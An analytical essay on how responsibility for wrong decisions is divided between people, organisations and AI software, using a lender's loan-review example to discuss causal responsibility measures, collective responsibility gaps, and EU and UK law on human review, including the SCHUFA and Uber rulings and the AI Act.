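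The lender's reviewer is in the same position as the bodyguard if she asks a fraudster for payslips and he forges them, but he would just as readily have forged bank statements if she had asked for those instead. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition under which her choice of document is not a cause of the harm, because changing the fraudster's action alone would have prevented it. Their definition also takes into account what each person knew at each step.

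They found a flaw in the 1/(k+1) measure too. Suppose a reviewer wrongly refuses an applicant on Monday, and would have refused him on Tuesday if she hadn't. She scores 1/2, because two of her actions would have had to change. A reviewer who would have refused him only on Monday scores 1, so the first reviewer's responsibility is halved because she would have repeated the mistake. Their own measures give both reviewers 1. In simulated card games, correcting for these problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the measure.

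Analysing a sequence of decisions is harder than analysing one decision, for two reasons. First, the number of combinations of changed actions grows quickly with the number of steps, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to look for causes. Second, records of what happened may fit several causal models that predict different results if someone had acted differently. More data of the same kind would not show which model is right, so the analyst has to add assumptions.

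With such assumptions, researchers can trace how one decision affects the outcome through later ones. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI jointly treating a patient with sepsis. In one failed treatment, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. The researchers estimate that overriding it and giving vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, would have had an 82% chance of success. They attribute 45.6% of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. Blaming the whole failure on step 10 would therefore hide how much depended on the later steps.

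Mu and Najib, in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, add the possibility that a person does the right thing and the harm happens anyway. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. Even with both braking, the chance of a crash was

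0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

so only the remaining 0.88 is anyone's responsibility. The Shapley value gives 0.64 of it to the first car and 0.24 to the second, because the first had more power to prevent the crash. By the same logic, if two reviewers both click through a file, the one with the sharper eye for mistakes gets the larger share. Mu and Najib build the measure into a formal logic, so that a designer can check claims about degrees of responsibility automatically before a system runs. They say that they are not formalising moral responsibility.

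### A rule for human-AI systems

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, applies causal models to deferral. In the version it studies, the person who receives a flagged case also sees the software's output. Qi and colleagues object that dividing blame by the Shapley value can place the most blame on whoever contributes most to the task. They also want to judge an AI by the standard it ought to meet, as well as by the difference it made.

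Their measure of overall blameworthiness compares the combined system with a process run by people alone. It is the increase in the probability of a wrong decision, reduced to allow for any savings, or 0 if there is no increase. The lender's deferral system makes 36 errors in 1,000 applications and the reviewer alone would make 100, so introducing the system has a blameworthiness of 0.

One approach to assigning responsibility for a single wrong decision starts by classifying the error as inevitable if people working alone would have made the same mistake, and avoidable if not.

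| | Inevitable | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | The person who decided | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Unflagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

The bottom-left cell looks strange, since flagging an inevitable error would not have prevented it. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking a person might help, even when it turns out that asking would not have helped.

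Qi and colleagues illustrate overall blameworthiness with essay grading. Two human assessors had each scored essays by eighth-grade students, and they replaced one assessor with GPT-4. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference grades and 0 is no better than chance, the mixed pair scored 0.478, so the researchers report a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. Subtracting from 1 treats the human-only process as perfect. That follows if the reference grades are the human assessors' own, but then the assessors are right by definition. The figure is also a gap in agreement, whereas they define blameworthiness as a difference between two probabilities of error.

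The second case study tests pneumonia detection on chest X-rays from a collection of 5,863 images. A weak image classifier stood in for the AI and a stronger one, ResNet-18, for the doctor. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, fell from 0.896 for the "doctor" alone to 0.831 for the combined system. The combined system made 158 errors, of which 73 were avoidable and 85 were inevitable. The AI had flagged only 2 of the inevitable ones. Under the rule, the doctor is responsible for 2 of the 158 errors, although the doctor alone would have made 85 of them. No person took part, so the study tests how the rule assigns responsibility, not how doctors behave.

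### Sixteen unflagged errors

In the lender's deferral system, the software is confident but wrong about 16 of 1,000 applicants. The reviewer would err on 10% of the cases where the software is confident. If her mistakes are independent of the software's, she would have got about 1.6 of the 16 wrong herself, so about 14.4 are avoidable. The rule assigns all 16 unflagged errors, avoidable or not, to the AI and the designer of the flagging. The reviewer is responsible for none of them, which seems right because she never saw the files. She is responsible for her 20 errors on the flagged files, provided she would have made the same mistakes without the software.

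It is less clear that the designer did anything wrong. The software could not distinguish the 16 files from the other 784 it was confident about. To catch them, the designer would have had to refer all 800 to the reviewer, who would have made 80 errors, compared with the software's 16. The rule depends on what would have happened if this one case had been flagged, but a designer chooses a policy for all cases. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the designer is not blameworthy for rejecting a policy that would have made a wrong letter more likely. He might still be blameworthy if a better policy was available, such as a different threshold or a second source of income data.

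"Whoever designed the flagging" may also refer to more than one person. The vendor built the part of the software that estimates confidence, and the manager may have set the cut-off. The rule does not divide responsibility between them.

### When the software misleads the reviewer

Suppose the software flags a file and shows the reviewer its score. She would have approved the loan on her own, but she refuses it because of the score, and the refusal is wrong. The error is avoidable, because people working alone would not have made it, so the rule assigns it to the AI and the designer of the flagging. Qi and colleagues justify this by arguing that the AI could have prevented the error by asking for help. But in this case the AI did ask for help, by flagging the file. The flagging worked, and the fault lay in the score or in the decision to show it.

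Their paper is inconsistent about such cases. The formal definition divides inevitable errors into flagged and unflagged, but the conclusion divides avoidable errors that way and says a person may be responsible for some of them. The conclusion is more sensible, because under the formal rule people are not responsible for errors caused by their own carelessness. Suppose the reviewer would make 20 mistakes on the 200 flagged files by herself, and copying the software's scores without reading adds 10 more. She would be responsible for the 20 she could not have avoided, but not for the 10 she could have avoided by reading the files.

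Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula handles this better because it accounts for what she should have believed about the score and how difficult it would have been to check. A persuasive score and a short time limit would both lower her blameworthiness, though not necessarily to zero.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) offers a method for estimating how much of the harm passed through the reviewer. Suppose an AI recommends treatment C and the patient does badly. A model might show that recommending treatment E would have led to a better result, either because E is the better treatment or because seeing E would have prompted the clinician to override the AI with something else. The method isolates the clinician's part by keeping C as the AI's recommendation but having the clinician respond as if the AI had recommended E. If the outcome improves, the AI's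 recommendation did harm by influencing the clinician. On a flagged loan file, the score influences the letter only through the reviewer, because she makes the decision.

All of these analyses require knowing what the reviewer would have decided without the score. This was easy in the X-ray study because the "doctor" was a program that could classify every image by itself. The lender could get similar evidence by having the reviewer record a provisional decision before she sees the score. Without a record like this, the complaints board would have only her word that the software misled her.

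### Why compare with people working alone?

When an organisation has just replaced a human-only process, that process is a natural baseline. Comparing the two shows which errors came with the new system, and a refused applicant may well ask whether a person would have treated him differently. Qi and colleagues also assume that introducing the AI improves efficiency but reduces accuracy, in which case the new system should be judged by whether it matches the old process's accuracy.

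The baseline is less useful if the people were not very good. If the lender's reviewers have always distrusted foreign bank records and the software learned to do the same, its wrongful refusals of those applicants count as inevitable. When it flags one and a reviewer confirms the refusal, the reviewer alone is responsible, not the designer who trained the software on her colleagues' old decisions. The baseline also doesn't show whether the organisation could have done better. In the earlier example, threshold referral left 66 errors per 1,000 and referring only self-employed applicants left 56. Both systems beat the reviewer's 100, so both have a blameworthiness of 0. Compared with the better system, the worse one has a blameworthiness of 0.01, before any allowance for cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach would reveal this difference because it compares an action with every available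 alternative.

### Responsibility without anyone to pay

In three of the four cells of the table, the rule assigns part of the responsibility to the AI. This is unproblematic if responsibility means only causal contribution. Chockler and Halpern, for example, describe using their measure to find which states of a computer program matter most to whether it meets its specification, without implying that those states are to blame. But the rule uses the same word for the software and the reviewer, and on Porter and colleagues' account the software cannot owe a duty, be liable or deserve blame.

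The AI's part of the responsibility has to pass to a person or an organisation, such as the vendor that trained the AI or the lender that chose to rely on it. The causal model does not determine which one. If a lender instead treated the AI's part as a share and split responsibility for the 16 errors equally between the software and the designer, it might offer each refused applicant half of his loss and leave the other half to the software, which has no money. The lender also could not send the software to a complaints board to explain the errors.

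## Can responsibility always be assigned to someone?

Responsibility is even harder to assign if an investigator cannot tell whose contribution caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues expect this problem in involved interaction, the setup they otherwise favour, in which the AI asks the human several real questions.

If the lender's reviewer only confirms or stops a refusal, a complaints board can examine two human choices, the decision to use the software and the decision to accept its output. If she instead answers ten questions while the software runs, each answer may affect what it computes and asks next. The record then shows more about how the refusal came about, but the board may struggle to tell which answer, or which piece of computation, made the difference. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility "unavoidable".

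Their own model gives a reason to doubt that. An oracle machine is deterministic, so a lender that keeps the application, the software version and the reviewer's answers can rerun the file with different answers. Suppose an applicant starts with a score of 600 and needs 620. A permanent job and a verified income each add 30 points, but the reviewer wrongly answers "no" to both questions. Correcting either answer would have raised the score to 630, so each mistake has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the applicant had needed 650, both answers would have had to change, and each mistake's degree of responsibility would be 1/2. The board can calculate either result from the log.

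Assigning responsibility gets harder when a changed answer leads to different questions, because the log doesn't contain her replies to questions she never saw. An analyst has to estimate those replies, much as Triantafyllou and colleagues did for the later steps of a sepsis treatment. If the software makes random choices, as language models usually do, the lender must also either store those choices or rerun the file many times and compare the results. Logs also have to be readable by people, and Baum and colleagues point out that a million machine-readable justifications are no help otherwise.

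Longer exchanges make responsibility harder to assign and the result less certain, but good records and causal models can recover much of what Chiodo and colleagues think is lost. Simple setups can be unclear too. It is easy to find the person who clicked "confirm", but blaming them for that reason is how a moral crumple zone forms, where someone takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. If the person instead answered ten logged questions, investigators can at least see what they were asked.

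### The Accountability Horizon

A preprint from April 2026 makes a much stronger claim. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that once AI systems are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individual parties can be legitimate. The parties include the AI systems as well as the people, and a legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: a party gets a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
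- Foreseeability: a party's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome given its action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share reaches some minimum size.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

Two measures of autonomy matter for the theorem. Executive autonomy is the probability that an AI system acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the uncertainty about the system's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. Compound autonomy is the product of the two. If the lender's software has an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.75, its compound autonomy is 0.6.

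The theorem also requires a feedback loop that contains at least one person and one AI system. The lender has such a loop if the software learns from the reviewer's corrections while she adjusts to its scores. C_min is the smallest loop of this kind, and |C_min| is the number of people and AI systems in it. The threshold, which Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon, is

1 − 1/|C_min|

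For a loop of one reviewer and one program, the threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the reviewer's corrections reach the program only through a colleague, the loop has three members and the threshold is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. When there are several AI systems in such loops, the lowest compound autonomy among them is compared with the threshold.

The proof has three steps. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a loop produces some outcomes on which nobody outside it has any effect, so only its members can have a share. They then argue that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 minus the compound autonomy, because part of the AI's behaviour depends on beliefs the others cannot see. At the lender that limit is 0.4. The reviewer and the software can therefore bear at most

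2 × 0.4 = 0.8

between them, while completeness requires 1. The remaining 0.2 belongs to nobody.

Three invented systems illustrate the theorem. A hospital's diagnostic and treatment software has a compound autonomy of 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.67. A group of trading agents has a compound autonomy of 0.621, and raising it to 0.70 would leave 10% of the responsibility unallocated. In the third system, officials review AI-drafted policy but the AI gets no feedback from them, so the theorem doesn't apply.

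### Where the proof breaks down

The final step is arithmetic, so the conclusion depends on the axioms and on the limit of 0.4. But two of the axioms, foreseeability and completeness, conflict even without AI. Suppose a clerk, deciding alone and without software, signs a refusal knowing there is a 2% chance it is wrong, and it is wrong. Foreseeability limits her share of the responsibility to 0.02, but completeness requires her to bear all of it. Satisfying both axioms would take fifty people, each rating the risk at 2%.

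Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that legitimate divisions always exist below the threshold, and at any level of autonomy when there is no feedback loop. The clerk's case is a counterexample. Their proof requires the parties' foresight values to add up to at least 1, which they assume by appeal to a legal test of causation, but in her case the values add up to 0.02. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame would also give her 0.02, but they don't require blame to add up to a particular total.

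The limit on foresight doesn't follow either. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the members of a loop must give the outcome a low probability because they have little information about it. But someone can know nothing about a particular file and still be nearly certain of the result. If the software refuses 90% of applicants with foreign bank records, anyone who has seen last month's figures can give the next such applicant a 0.9 probability of refusal, whatever the software's internal state. A related bound in the paper's appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the bound the theorem uses omits it.

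The first step, which excludes everyone outside the loop, matters most to an organisation. At the lender it would exclude the manager, even though his cut-off is an input to the loop and changing it changes which letters go out. Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument that outsiders have no effect overlooks such inputs. An article on AIhub makes the broader point that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and chose to deploy it.

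Another assumption is that an AI system follows its own policy with a probability equal to its executive autonomy, and otherwise follows a human-aligned one. Executive autonomy is the chance that the system does something its supervisor would not approve. A system that never does so has an executive autonomy of 0 and, on this assumption, must choose exactly as the human-aligned policy would. This rules out an agent that makes its own choices within approved limits, which is what many organisations want. Tibebu and Shemtaga concede that the assumption is less natural for systems that learn human intentions only implicitly from training data. They offer a variant that avoids the assumption, but it relies on the same jump from little information to low probability.

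Their computer experiments cannot settle any of this. They generated 3,000 random collectives of five people and five AI systems each and found no exceptions: the unallocated share was zero for every collective below the threshold and positive for every one above it that had a feedback loop. They calculated that share as

1 − |C_min| × (1 − compound autonomy)

which is positive exactly when compound autonomy exceeds the threshold, so no exception was possible. Tibebu and Shemtaga say themselves that the experiments check only the model's internal consistency, and that testing it on real organisations would require estimates of autonomy from working systems.

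This leaves a simple inequality. If each of n parties can bear at most a share s of the responsibility, together they can bear all of it only if n × s is at least 1. Using this as a design guide would have strange results. A lender above the threshold could get below it by routing the reviewer's corrections through a colleague who foresees just as little, because 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This would add another person to blame without improving anyone's understanding of the software. Even below the threshold, people may not be able to bear all the responsibility. With a compound autonomy of 0.3, the reviewer could bear at most 0.7, and the software would have to take the other 0.3.

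The model also conflicts with part of Chiodo and colleagues' trade-off. In the model, software that reveals more of its beliefs to a supervisor has lower epistemic autonomy, so explanation makes responsibility easier to allocate. The two papers agree only that the difficulty arises in the back-and-forth between people and machines.

### Dropping an axiom

The law routinely assigns liability in ways that break these axioms. Strict liability can make a party pay for harm without proof of fault, so the party may owe damages even for harm it could not have foreseen. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing to bring it about, which violates attributability. Under joint and several liability, two defendants may each owe all of a £9,000 loss, so their shares add up to 2, although the injured party can collect the money only once.

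Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this last doctrine in support of completeness, because it leaves no part of the loss unassigned. But it does so by dropping the requirement that shares sum to 1. They also acknowledge that their impossibility result no longer holds if attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, a view they associate with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. So even if the theorem were repaired, it would apply to only one way of dividing responsibility. Legal rules can ensure that somebody pays for a loss, but whoever pays may not deserve blame.

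### Gaps and diffusion in groups

Group decisions can leave nobody responsible even when no AI is involved. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count a person as responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Their example is the launch of American nuclear missiles, which requires an order from the President and two officers to turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If the President gives the order and the officers don't turn their keys, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because neither officer could guarantee that the other would act.

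A lender that requires two signatures on a loan has the same structure. Suppose two reviewers decide independently, and either both sign or neither does.

| Rule | Both sign a loan that ruins the borrower | Neither signs a loan the applicant deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Both signatures required | Both responsible | Nobody responsible |
| One signature enough | Nobody responsible | Both responsible |

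Each rule prevents a responsibility gap for one kind of mistake but creates one for the other. Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone knows what has already happened, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of events includes a point where one person alone can secure either outcome. A dean who can decide a question herself or hand it to a committee has this power, so she is responsible for whatever the committee decides. By the same reasoning, a manager who could decide any loan himself remains responsible when he passes it to a panel.

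The definition needs changing when people lack information. Someone who draws the short straw could have picked the long one, but did not know which it was. Naumov and Tao therefore also require that the person knew which action would have prevented the outcome. This makes it harder to hold a reviewer responsible for a file she had no time to open.

It can also be a problem when several people are responsible, because each can blame the others. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study procedures in which people act in turn and see all earlier moves. With two people, the only way to ensure that they never share responsibility is to let one of them decide alone. With more than two, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship, in which the group chooses one person to decide alone.

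These results look bleak partly because they cover responsibility for both outcomes, "yes" and "no". In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider only responsibility for bad outcomes, and find many procedures that are less trivial and avoid both gaps and diffusion. The order in which people act can help. In one example, a dance team of one woman and two men will be disqualified unless the woman and at least one of the men wear the same colour. None of them can guarantee success if they choose independently, but if the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure.

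Having people decide in order doesn't always ensure that someone is responsible. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board decides first and refuses, the governor can no longer grant clemency, but the board could not have guaranteed it either, because the governor could still have refused. If the prisoner is innocent, neither is responsible under this definition. Jiang and Naumov also show that checking a procedure for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard when the procedure is written as a logical formula. Writing out every combination of actions makes the check easier, but 30 people with two options each produce over a billion combinations.

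Whether there is a responsibility gap also depends on how much power a person must have had over the outcome to count as responsible. If a refusal stands unless two reviewers both object, and neither does, Naumov and Tao's definition makes nobody responsible, because neither reviewer alone could have guaranteed that the refusal was overturned. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each reviewer a responsibility of 1/2. Requiring a guarantee is very demanding when people work together, and an organisation that relied on this test would excuse both reviewers for not reading the file.

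In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees use a weaker test, under which a person is responsible if they contributed to an outcome and had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. They prove that even under this test, any procedure without a dictator must allow either gaps or what they call fragmentation, where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome.

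Suppose a hiring committee splits its votes equally between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. Only the chair is responsible both for hiring a social choice theorist and for hiring a man. The member who voted for Alice is responsible only for the first, and the member who voted for Charlie only for the second.

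Braham and van Hees think fragmentation is usually the lesser evil, though it makes it harder to compare how responsible each person is. A similar division of responsibility would suit the lender. The reviewer could answer for confirming a file she had time to read, the manager for how little time she had, and the vendor for software that treats a 34-year-old as a minor. Braham and van Hees call a procedure complete if at least one person is responsible for each feature of the outcome. They don't require shares of responsibility to sum to 1, so Tibebu and Shemtaga's contradiction doesn't arise.

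### Are gaps a serious problem?

Philosophers who argue about responsibility gaps use "responsible" in several senses. Matthias holds that the gap is real because nobody has enough control over a learning machine. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Königs questions whether any of these gaps is a serious problem, and Tibebu and Shemtaga group him with those who think existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty.

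The distinction between kinds of gap helps with the 16 applicants whom the lender's software confidently got wrong. If the designer chose the best available policy, perhaps nobody is culpable for those errors. But the lender can still appoint people to explain refusals to applicants, report to the regulator, and prevent further mistakes. They need access to the records and the authority to act, but they don't have to be blameworthy. That may be enough for a refused loan, since the applicant mostly wants an explanation and a new decision. It is less satisfying after a death, when relatives may want to find someone who deserves punishment. Danaher calls the lack of such a person a "retribution gap".

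Baum and colleagues extend the idea of answering without blame to what they call strict moral answerability. They argue that a person who sets an AI agent to work owes an explanation for the harm it does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. If a professor's email agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, she has to explain whether her instructions protected confidentiality and whether she checked the agent's work often enough for the risks involved, whether or not she foresaw that message.

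They claim that this closes the responsibility gap. It closes the gap in answerability, but Matthias could reply that his gap concerned control, and that she still had no control over the message itself. Who is right depends on whether an organisation needs someone to blame or someone to answer.

Baum and colleagues accept that their account instead produces an abundance of responsibility, because the organisation must also appoint a competent overseer and the provider must supply a system that a person can oversee. They think this is manageable, but it is close to what Naumov and Tao call diffusion and carries the same risk of a "circle of blame". The lender can reduce that risk by deciding in advance who answers the applicant first, even if the manager and the vendor must answer later.

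## When does human review satisfy the law?

Some of the lender's legal duties apply before anyone suffers a loss. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require people to oversee high-risk systems. The lender can break these rules even when it correctly refuses a loan, so it needs to know whether its human review satisfies them before anyone complains.

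### What Article 22 prohibits

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

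If all three conditions hold, the lender may make the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the applicant has given explicit consent. This restriction applies whether or not the applicant objects. A lender that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

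That leaves the lender two lawful ways to send refusals. It can involve the reviewer in each decision, so that Article 22 doesn't apply, or it can automate refusals under an exception and make her available to applicants who ask. The second may do more for applicants than a random check. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 people refused each week ask for a human, and 10 of the 20 who were wrongly refused are among them. The reviewer has time for all 30 files. If she recognises half the mistakes she sees, as before, she corrects

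10 × 0.5 = 5

letters a week, compared with half a letter when she opened 50 files at random. The other ten people get nothing, though, and the figure depends on applicants knowing that they can ask.

A reviewer who hears such requests doesn't fit any form of the switch role that Baum and Laux describe. She acts after the letter has taken effect, as a manager reading the weekly log does, but unlike the manager she can change that letter as well as later ones.

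The idea of "meaningful human involvement" comes from guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The phrase does not appear in Article 22 itself. In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) explains that under these guidelines the involvement must be more than symbolic and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A lender can grant that authority in a job description, but it is harder to show that anyone uses it.

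### When the score is already the decision

The *SCHUFA* case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

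The Court rejected that division of labour. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". The Court held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays such a determining role. Otherwise the applicant might be unable to get an explanation, because the agency could reply that it had decided nothing and the bank generally would not know how the agency had reached the score.

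The Court did not find SCHUFA in violation of Article 22. It sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exception allowed the scoring, as the law firm Michalsons notes. Nor did it assess how any bank employee worked. It treated the score as the decision, and no bank employee had a role in the scoring, even if one held a gate role for the loan. Chiodo and colleagues read the judgment differently. They say that the Court found a violation because the banks' staff, who appeared to make the final decision, had come to do only trivial monitoring.

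Their reading also conflicts with their own model. They argue that a bank employee who accepts everyone above a threshold and refuses everyone below it turns the process into a total function, which needs no human. But in their model they classify the software, not the person's behaviour. If a different answer from the employee would have changed the letter, she faced a real query, however mechanically she answered it.

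Whether lenders draw "strongly" on a score is a question of fact, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and the Court took the German court's answer as given. A lender can check its own practice by looking at low scores separately. Suppose its reviewer approves 10 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants and refuses 200 of 1,000 high-scoring ones. She departs from the software in 210 of 2,000 cases, or 10.5%, which looks like independent judgement. But she still refused 99% of the low-scoring applicants, and the Court relied on a finding of that kind.

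The Court did not ask why the banks followed the scores. A careful reviewer who agreed with an accurate model could produce the same 99%, so good review does not necessarily keep a score outside Article 22.

The judgment's reach is less clear when a lender runs a vendor's model itself. The Court worried about a gap between two companies, but here the applicant can put all his questions to one. If a court treats the letter as the decision, the outcome depends on whether the reviewer was really involved.

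### Two reviewers and one interview

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined that question in April 2023, in one of three rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes the procedure Uber presented to the court. Software applied dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then decided. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

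The court of first instance had concluded that there was meaningful human intervention. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, the court relied on Uber's explanation that specialists investigated each signal and that two of them had to agree before an account was closed.

The appeal court wanted evidence of what the team had done. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, reports that Uber did not show that the work of its risk team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and used the conversations to decide whether to make the block permanent. It held that Uber had breached Article 22 for three of the four drivers.

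The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had given him a personal interview before closing his account, which the court held made actual human intervention plausible enough. Article 22 does not generally require an interview, but this one served as evidence for Uber. The lender would have similar evidence if its reviewer phoned an applicant about his payslips and recorded what he said.

Formal models would put all four drivers' cases in the same category. According to Uber, no closure could go ahead without the two employees, so both held a gate role in every case. If they could only confirm or stop a closure, all four cases were also trivial monitoring in Chiodo and colleagues' terms. But the court distinguished the driver who had an interview from those who did not. Review by someone who can only allow or stop a decision can therefore satisfy Article 22, though requiring approval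 from two people is not always enough.

The court also ruled on what the companies had to explain. According to WageIndicator, the dispute in the Ola case covered matters including Ola's fraud probability score, drivers' earning profiles and the allocation of journeys. Metikoš reports that the court largely granted the drivers' requests across the three cases. In one Uber case, Uber had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weights at an aggregate level, and in the Ola case, Ola had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons. The court rejected both companies' claims that they could withhold this information as trade secrets, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose author advised the drivers' lawyer.

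Uber did not fully comply. Personnel Today reports that the Amsterdam District Court later ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. A separate Dutch collective action from 2026 concerns decisions that no human reviews. The foundation WIE International alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating trips automatically, according to a document on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website.

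The appeal court limited this right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš objects that an algorithm may be crucial even when a person takes the final decision. He contrasts the ruling with a 2020 decision in which the Austrian data protection authority granted an explanation in such a case. The Dutch reading gives a lender a reason beyond avoiding the prohibition to claim that its reviewer is involved, because it would then have to tell applicants less about the model. An applicant may need that information to show that the reviewer was only a formality.

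### The UK's new wording

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. The new articles define a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes credit scoring. The government can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

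The consequence of failing the test has changed more than the test itself. The general prohibition now covers only significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other decisions, a UK lender can rely on software alone if it has a lawful basis for using the data, tells applicants about the decisions, and lets them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. If a lender treats its decisions as human because it has a token reviewer, it would break the law by leaving out these safeguards, not by automating the decisions.

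As Chiodo and colleagues summarise it, 2025 guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, requires a person to weigh up and interpret the software's output before applying it to someone. The guidance predates the new articles taking effect. Chiodo and colleagues equate this requirement with an endpoint action, but either can occur without the other. A reviewer who studies the score and the file before clicking "approve" or "stop" has weighed the output, although her setup is trivial monitoring. A reviewer who picks the first of three loan offers without reading them has performed an endpoint action without weighing the output.

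### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Some systems on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if they do only preparatory work, unless they profile people. The vendor therefore can't avoid it by describing its score as preparation for the reviewer's decision, an argument that also failed for SCHUFA.

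The Act divides oversight duties between the provider and the deployer and lists what the person assigned to oversee the system must be able to do.

| Party | What the Act requires | What this could mean at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Build in oversight measures where feasible, and identify those the deployer must take. | The vendor supplies a way to reverse a refusal and explains when scores are unreliable. |
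| Deployer (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, assign competent and trained people, and give them authority and support. Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. | The manager trains the reviewer, lets her reverse refusals and gives her time to do it. |
| Assigned person | Be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. | The reviewer can recognise the child's age beside a grown man's photograph and prevent the refusal. |

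The abilities in the last row apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and they do not make the assigned person legally answerable under these articles. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to staff the role properly. Chiodo and colleagues say that the Act gives the human demanding duties to protect people's health, safety and rights, but Article 14 states this protection as an aim, not as the human's duty. If the lender gives its reviewer 1,000 files and time for 50, the lender is responsible for the lack of support.

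"Support" is not defined precisely enough to determine how many minutes a reviewer should get per file. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification the EU has recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the requirements to the extent that the standard covers them. Delays in producing those standards were a main reason the European Commission gave for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules.

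The EU agreed to the postponement in its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, Article 22 remains the lender's more immediate concern. After that, both laws will apply to the same refusal.

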